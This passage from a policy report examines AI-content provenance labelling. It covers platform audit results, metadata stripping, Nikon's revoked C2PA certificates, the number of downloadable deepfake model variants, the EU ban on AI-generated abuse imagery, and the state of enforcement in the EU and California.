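| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, partly because Google had become more consistent about adding signed metadata to its generators' output. Meta did not seem to attach any to pictures from meta.ai, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. According to IPTC's summary of the audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. The system can therefore work when the generator adds a mark that the platform checks for.

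The Washington Post found a different fault when it uploaded an AI video with signed metadata to eight large platforms. According to the copy in the AI Incident Database, all eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube added a warning, which it put in the video's description, where few viewers would see it. If a platform reads the metadata, shows a clear label and then discards the metadata, its own users are informed, but a journalist who later downloads the file gets no metadata. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data and sometimes use it only internally.

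Those involved disagree about why labelling has fallen short. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the first audit and described labelling as work in progress. David Evan Harris, who helped to write California's law, concluded from the second audit that these companies' voluntary promises cannot be taken seriously. Platforms also have a commercial reason to hesitate over labelling. In the Politico article that Uuk summarises, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that engagement drops sharply once people know that content is AI-generated.

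Indicator posted files from well-known commercial generators and had no reason to hide their origin. This was an easy case, and platforms would presumably label less of the content from which someone had deliberately removed the provenance data. None of these tests covered China's domestic platforms, where labels have been compulsory since September 2025, so they cannot show whether a legal requirement works better than a voluntary promise.

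### Nikon's revoked certificates

Even when a signature survives, it can be false. In August 2025 Nikon enabled its Z6III camera to sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Within days a photographer showed that the camera could be made to sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked the certificates it had issued.

The camera's software applied a genuine signature to the wrong picture without anyone breaking the cryptography, and checking software would have accepted it. C2PA warns that a valid signature does not make a statement true, and this applies even to the most trusted kind of signer, a sealed device from a large manufacturer.

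Revoking the certificates limited the damage, but it also removed evidence of authenticity from genuine photographs signed with them. A photographer who had relied on the signature to defend her work would have had to find other evidence. The case should especially concern California, which from 2028 will require new cameras and phones to mark genuine recordings. A similar fault in a popular phone would affect far more pictures.

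### Abuse made with downloadable tools

A mandate most needs to reach fraud, sexual abuse imagery and deceptive deepfakes, but nobody appears to have a reliable figure for the share of this content that comes from downloadable models. Checking pictures for marks cannot provide that figure, because an unmarked picture may come from an open generator that never added a mark, from a hosted service whose mark someone removed, or from a file that lost its metadata on a social network. An investigator who has only the picture often cannot tell which of these happened.

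There is better evidence that the tools exist and attract users. Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute, in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making pictures of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96 per cent of the variants depicted women. Such a variant is usually a small add-on to an open image model, trained on a few pictures of the target.

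The download count doesn't measure the number of victims or images. One person may download a variant and never use it, while another may make thousands of images with it, and some variants depict celebrities for harmless purposes. The count does show that using an altered model no longer takes special skill, because someone else has already done the training. It also suggests that accidental weakening of watermarks matters in practice. Meta's researchers weakened an image generator's watermark by training the model on only 50 unmarked pictures of one kind of object, much as people do when they make these add-ons.

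The EU has stopped relying on marks for the worst AI-generated material. On 2 December it banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit pictures of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers providers that intend such output. It also covers providers whose systems can foreseeably produce it without significant technical modification, unless they have reasonable and adequate safeguards (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for a missing mark.

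The ban suits abuse imagery because a victim is harmed even when every viewer knows the picture is fake. It is still hard to apply to open-weight models, because the developer of a general image model can argue that its model produces such pictures only after significant modification, and whoever modified it may be anonymous. But unlike the marking rule, which does not cover users of unmarked generators, the ban also applies to people who use a system to make this material.

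### The position after 2 December

As of early December, neither the EU nor California appears to have fined anyone for a missing mark. This is unsurprising in the EU, where the duty has covered older systems for only a few days and the national authorities that will enforce most of it have no agreed test of robustness. It is also unsurprising in California. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county lawyers can all bring cases there, but SB 1000 has since rewritten the providers' duties, so a prosecutor acting on the August audit would first have to establish which version of the law applied.

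The laws may have had an effect even without fines. Anthropic attributes its watermark to the AI Act, and it extended the mark to older models before the December deadline. Google had marked Gemini's text two years earlier without being required to, so not every mark in use since August results from a mandate. Nobody has published the share of new AI content that carried a readable mark before August or the share that carries one now. Comparing the two would help separate the effect of the laws from a trend that was already under way.

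The next change, which will be easier to measure, comes on 1 January 2027, when California's law will start requiring large platforms to show users the provenance data in what people post. *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Becker, the law's author, has called it "a global standard". Indicator's figures from March, when Instagram labelled only one AI picture in seven, provide a baseline. Repeating the audit in spring 2027 would show whether that rate has changed. It would take much longer to find out whether people who make deceptive pictures have moved to generators that do not mark their output, because those people do not submit their files for audits.
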